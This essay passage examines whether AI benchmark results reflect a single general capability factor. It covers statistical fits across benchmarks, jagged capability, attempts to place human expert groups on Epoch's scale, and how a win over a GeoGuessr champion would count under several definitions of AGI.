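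This is the formula that relates a player's skill to the difficulty of a quizbowl question, with a slope added. If the slope is 2, a model whose ability is 0.5 units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73%. A computer adjusts all the numbers together to fit the known scores as closely as possible. This lets researchers compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

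Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. One exception was GeoBench, the GeoGuessr test, where Gemini models did better than their capability numbers predicted and several Claude models did worse. The pattern was reversed on a programming test. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Google optimised its models more for images and Anthropic more for code.

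Epoch AI rescales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, because some models are much better in one field than you would expect from their general score. A highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is excellent in its own field.

Two numbers predict a model's scores better than one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of a model's scores, predicted them from the rest, and were typically off by 4.6 points out of 100. Their first number tracks overall strength. The second separates models that are relatively better at coding and long documents from those that are relatively better at web research and competition mathematics. An error of 4.6 points hardly matters when judging whether a model is any good at a task, but it matters a lot when comparing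 top performers. In GeoRC, less than one percentage point separated the two best experts at naming countries.

Other studies found different second dimensions. Epoch AI's analysis found "Claudiness", a tendency to be good at working as an agent but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which Claude models showed most strongly. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* found that the second dimension was the harness, the software around the model. This matters for comparing hobbies, because part of the difference between a model's results at two games may come from the harness.

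### Where does the factor come from?

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from mixing old models with new ones. GPT-2, from 2019, is worse than any current model at nearly everything, so a set of models that includes both old and new will show high correlations between almost any two tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and gives the same caution. Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is often little more than a stand-in for the models' size.

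The factor may be weaker among models of similar age. Krakauer grouped the models by release date and found that, on four benchmarks, the first component's share peaked at 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It fell to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release reasoning models. A second dimension seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall, which is roughly the difference between contest programming and trivia. But only four models in the later group had all the scores he needed, so the fall could be due to chance.

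Epoch AI's *Claudiness* article describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores, with results on different tasks rising together. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

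The difference matters for hobbies because few customers ask for skill at quizbowl or birdwatching. In the deep world, models should keep improving at these hobbies even if nobody works on them, while in the contingent world an obscure hobby should lag until a developer works on it. The article counts Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests testing whether an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark still follows the general factor. A hobby would make a good test if outsiders could find out which hobbies developers had trained on.

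*A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, roughly grouped 27 measures by how similarly models performed on them. It put GeoGuessr with tests of science and competition mathematics and with Epoch's general index, and it put chess puzzles with tests of building websites and fixing software. Many pairs of tests had only a few models in common, so the groups may not hold up. Still, they don't support the idea that each hobby uses a separate ability in a model.

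### Uneven capability

A general factor is compatible with very uneven ability. Suppose one model beats 95% of people at trivia and 10% at counting objects in pictures, while a newer model beats 99% and 20%. The newer model is better at both tasks, so scores on the two tasks are perfectly correlated across these models, but both models are still far better at trivia than at counting, relative to people. The factor describes how models differ from one another, while the argument about top hobbyists depends on how models differ from people.

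Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" intelligence, a term they credit to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes pockets of high competence alongside pockets of high error. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI greatly improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. This unevenness is more troublesome than being worse at hard tasks, because users can't easily guess where the AI will fail.

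*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further examples:

- On a set of AI research tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.
- In a simple simulated business, every model tested in 2025 had some runs that collapsed into loops from which it never recovered.
- Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

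The first two results are out of date. OpenAI's system has since won a two-day programming contest, so a long time limit no longer guarantees that people will win. The result about robots reveals a gap in the comparisons with hobbyists, nearly all of which cover activities done on a screen. If they also included juggling, rock climbing and woodwork, current systems would look much narrower.

Unevenness also appears within a single hobby. In GeoGuesser Bench, skill at locating a scene only weakly predicted skill at exploring it. The same may be true of tasks that seem even more closely related. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) trained a network on an artificial task that required adding up records, then combining one of the sums with earlier events to make a prediction. The network learned only a patchy version of the sums, which explained part of its failure to predict correctly.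 With large models, people usually don't know which intermediate steps a task requires, so such gaps are hard to find in advance.

How jagged a model looks depends partly on the comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question whether jaggedness is a fundamental property of AI or an artefact of measuring it against people. If models were the standard, people would look jagged, because they can count the objects in a picture but can't reach 96% accuracy on *Jeopardy!* clues or write a working program in a minute. This weakens the claim that models have an odd or inferior kind of intelligence, but it doesn't help predict a model's level at one hobby from its level at another. Models' strengths and weaknesses differ from people's under either standard, so intuitions from human talent are unreliable.

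### Placing people on the scale

This problem arose in a 2026 attempt to place people on Epoch's scale. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* treated groups of people as if they were models, using the groups' scores from earlier studies.

| People or model | Position on the scale |
|---|---|
| Top performers | 4.53 |
| Several domain experts working as a committee | 2.97 |
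| GPT-5, for comparison | 2.81 |
| Individual domain experts | 2.54 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Average people | 0.55 |

A skilled generalist is someone with an advanced education in a different field, and a domain expert usually has a doctorate in the field being tested. According to these estimates, the leading models passed generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. The Policy Lab projects that they will match top performers around October 2027.

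The figure for top performers rests on only two scores. A leading GeoGuessr player scored 90% on GeoBench, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on a set of hard competition problems. Because these are different people, the "top performer" is a composite with championship skill in both fields, and the scale does not represent someone who is brilliant at GeoGuessr but ordinary at mathematics.

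The figure is also very sensitive to small changes in those scores. Rearranging Ho and colleagues' formula gives

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 90% puts a person 2.20 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 95% puts them 2.94 units above it. The Policy Lab's dates imply that the leading models gain about 0.8 units a year, so a five-point difference on one test could equal almost a year of AI progress. The published range for the forecast, May 2027 to March 2028, leaves out uncertainty about where the top performers belong on this scale.

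The researchers also had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks to get a sensible order of human groups. Most of the 8 were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. With them included, average humans ranked as more capable than both generalists and domain experts. This was partly because experts had rarely taken the easy tests, but it also shows that a scale of difficulty for models doesn't work as one for people. The ranking of human groups therefore applies only to technical and scientific questions like those in the remaining benchmarks.

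A reader objected that average humans, generalists and experts all still have jobs, so AI can't have surpassed them in any general sense. The Policy Lab replied that its claim covers only accuracy on closed-ended benchmark tasks. The result is useful evidence that leading models had overtaken typical specialists at answering test questions by 2025, but it provides little evidence about how they compare with champions.

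Experts are 1.00 above generalists and top performers are 1.99 above experts, but this doesn't mean the second difference in ability is twice as large. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the steps on such a scale are equal because of the statistical model's assumptions, as they are for IQ.

### What would a win over a champion mean?

Suppose a general-purpose model beat the reigning GeoGuessr champion over several hundred rounds, playing by the rules. This win would count very differently under the three best-known frameworks for judging general intelligence.

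On the "Levels of AGI" scale, a system's general rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do far better on a few. For example, a model tested on 50 tasks might reach at least the median of skilled adults on 35, the 90th percentile on 20 and the level of a champion on 3. It would be rated "Competent", because 35 is a majority and 20 is not. Beating the GeoGuessr champion would raise the number of champion-level tasks to 4 but leave the general rating unchanged. The model would be rated "Superhuman" at GeoGuessr, as would a specialist system that could do nothing else.

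Morris and colleagues also require general systems to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help. Several models in GeoGuesser Bench lacked the similar ability to tell when they had seen enough to answer. The scale's weak point is the phrase "most tasks", because there is no agreed list of tasks, and a list of hobbies could produce a different rating from a list of office work.

*A Definition of AGI* would give the win almost no weight. It divides human ability into ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total. Its questions cover what well-educated people can commonly do, so recognising bollards adds nothing to the score. GPT-5 scored 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4. It scored 9 or 10 out of 10 for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 0 for storing new long-term memories.

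In the paper, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that strengths can disguise such weaknesses, creating an "illusion of general capability". For example, a model can make up for not remembering anything from last week by holding a huge amount of text in its working memory. A GeoGuessr match would not expose this problem, since each round starts afresh.

GPT-5's overall score depends on how one combines its scores in the ten areas. Those scores were 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, which average 5.7. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 0 because one score is 0. Raising that score to 1 would lift the geometric mean to 4.9, so this method exaggerates small changes in the weakest area. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares a range of averages between and beyond these two. It argues that a serious deficiency in one area usually impairs a person as a whole.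 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the original definition of AGI even more strictly, as requiring the level of an educated adult in every area, so that strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another.

In Google DeepMind's later framework, Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of ten mental faculties instead of a single total. The profile shows the percentage of adults that a system beats in each faculty. They admit that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten might not match the full range of human ability, because a sample of ordinary adults includes few people with extreme talent. A sample of 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including anyone from the top 0.01% at a given skill. The GeoGuessr win would add information that such a profile almost certainly lacks.

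In a 2019 paper, François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, argued that a test score measures skill, whereas intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. As Krakauer summarises the argument, a developer can make a system skilled by using enough training data, without the system gaining any general ability to reason. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same GeoGuessr score, one after 2,000 rounds and the other after 200,000, they are equally skilled, but the first learned more efficiently.

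By this standard, beating the champion would show almost nothing about a model's intelligence until the developer revealed how the model had prepared. The available evidence about training counts against models. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Hugging Face's small model improved a lot after seeing only 200 locations, but it had already learned most of its geography.

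As Chollet's distinction shows, the weakest point in the argument from many hobbies is the step from many skills to a general ability. A model could be skilled at many hobbies because it learns efficiently or because it has had an enormous amount of practice, and we can't tell which from its results at those hobbies. The difference matters to someone who wants to know how the model will do at a game nobody has invented yet, but not to someone who only wants a photograph located.
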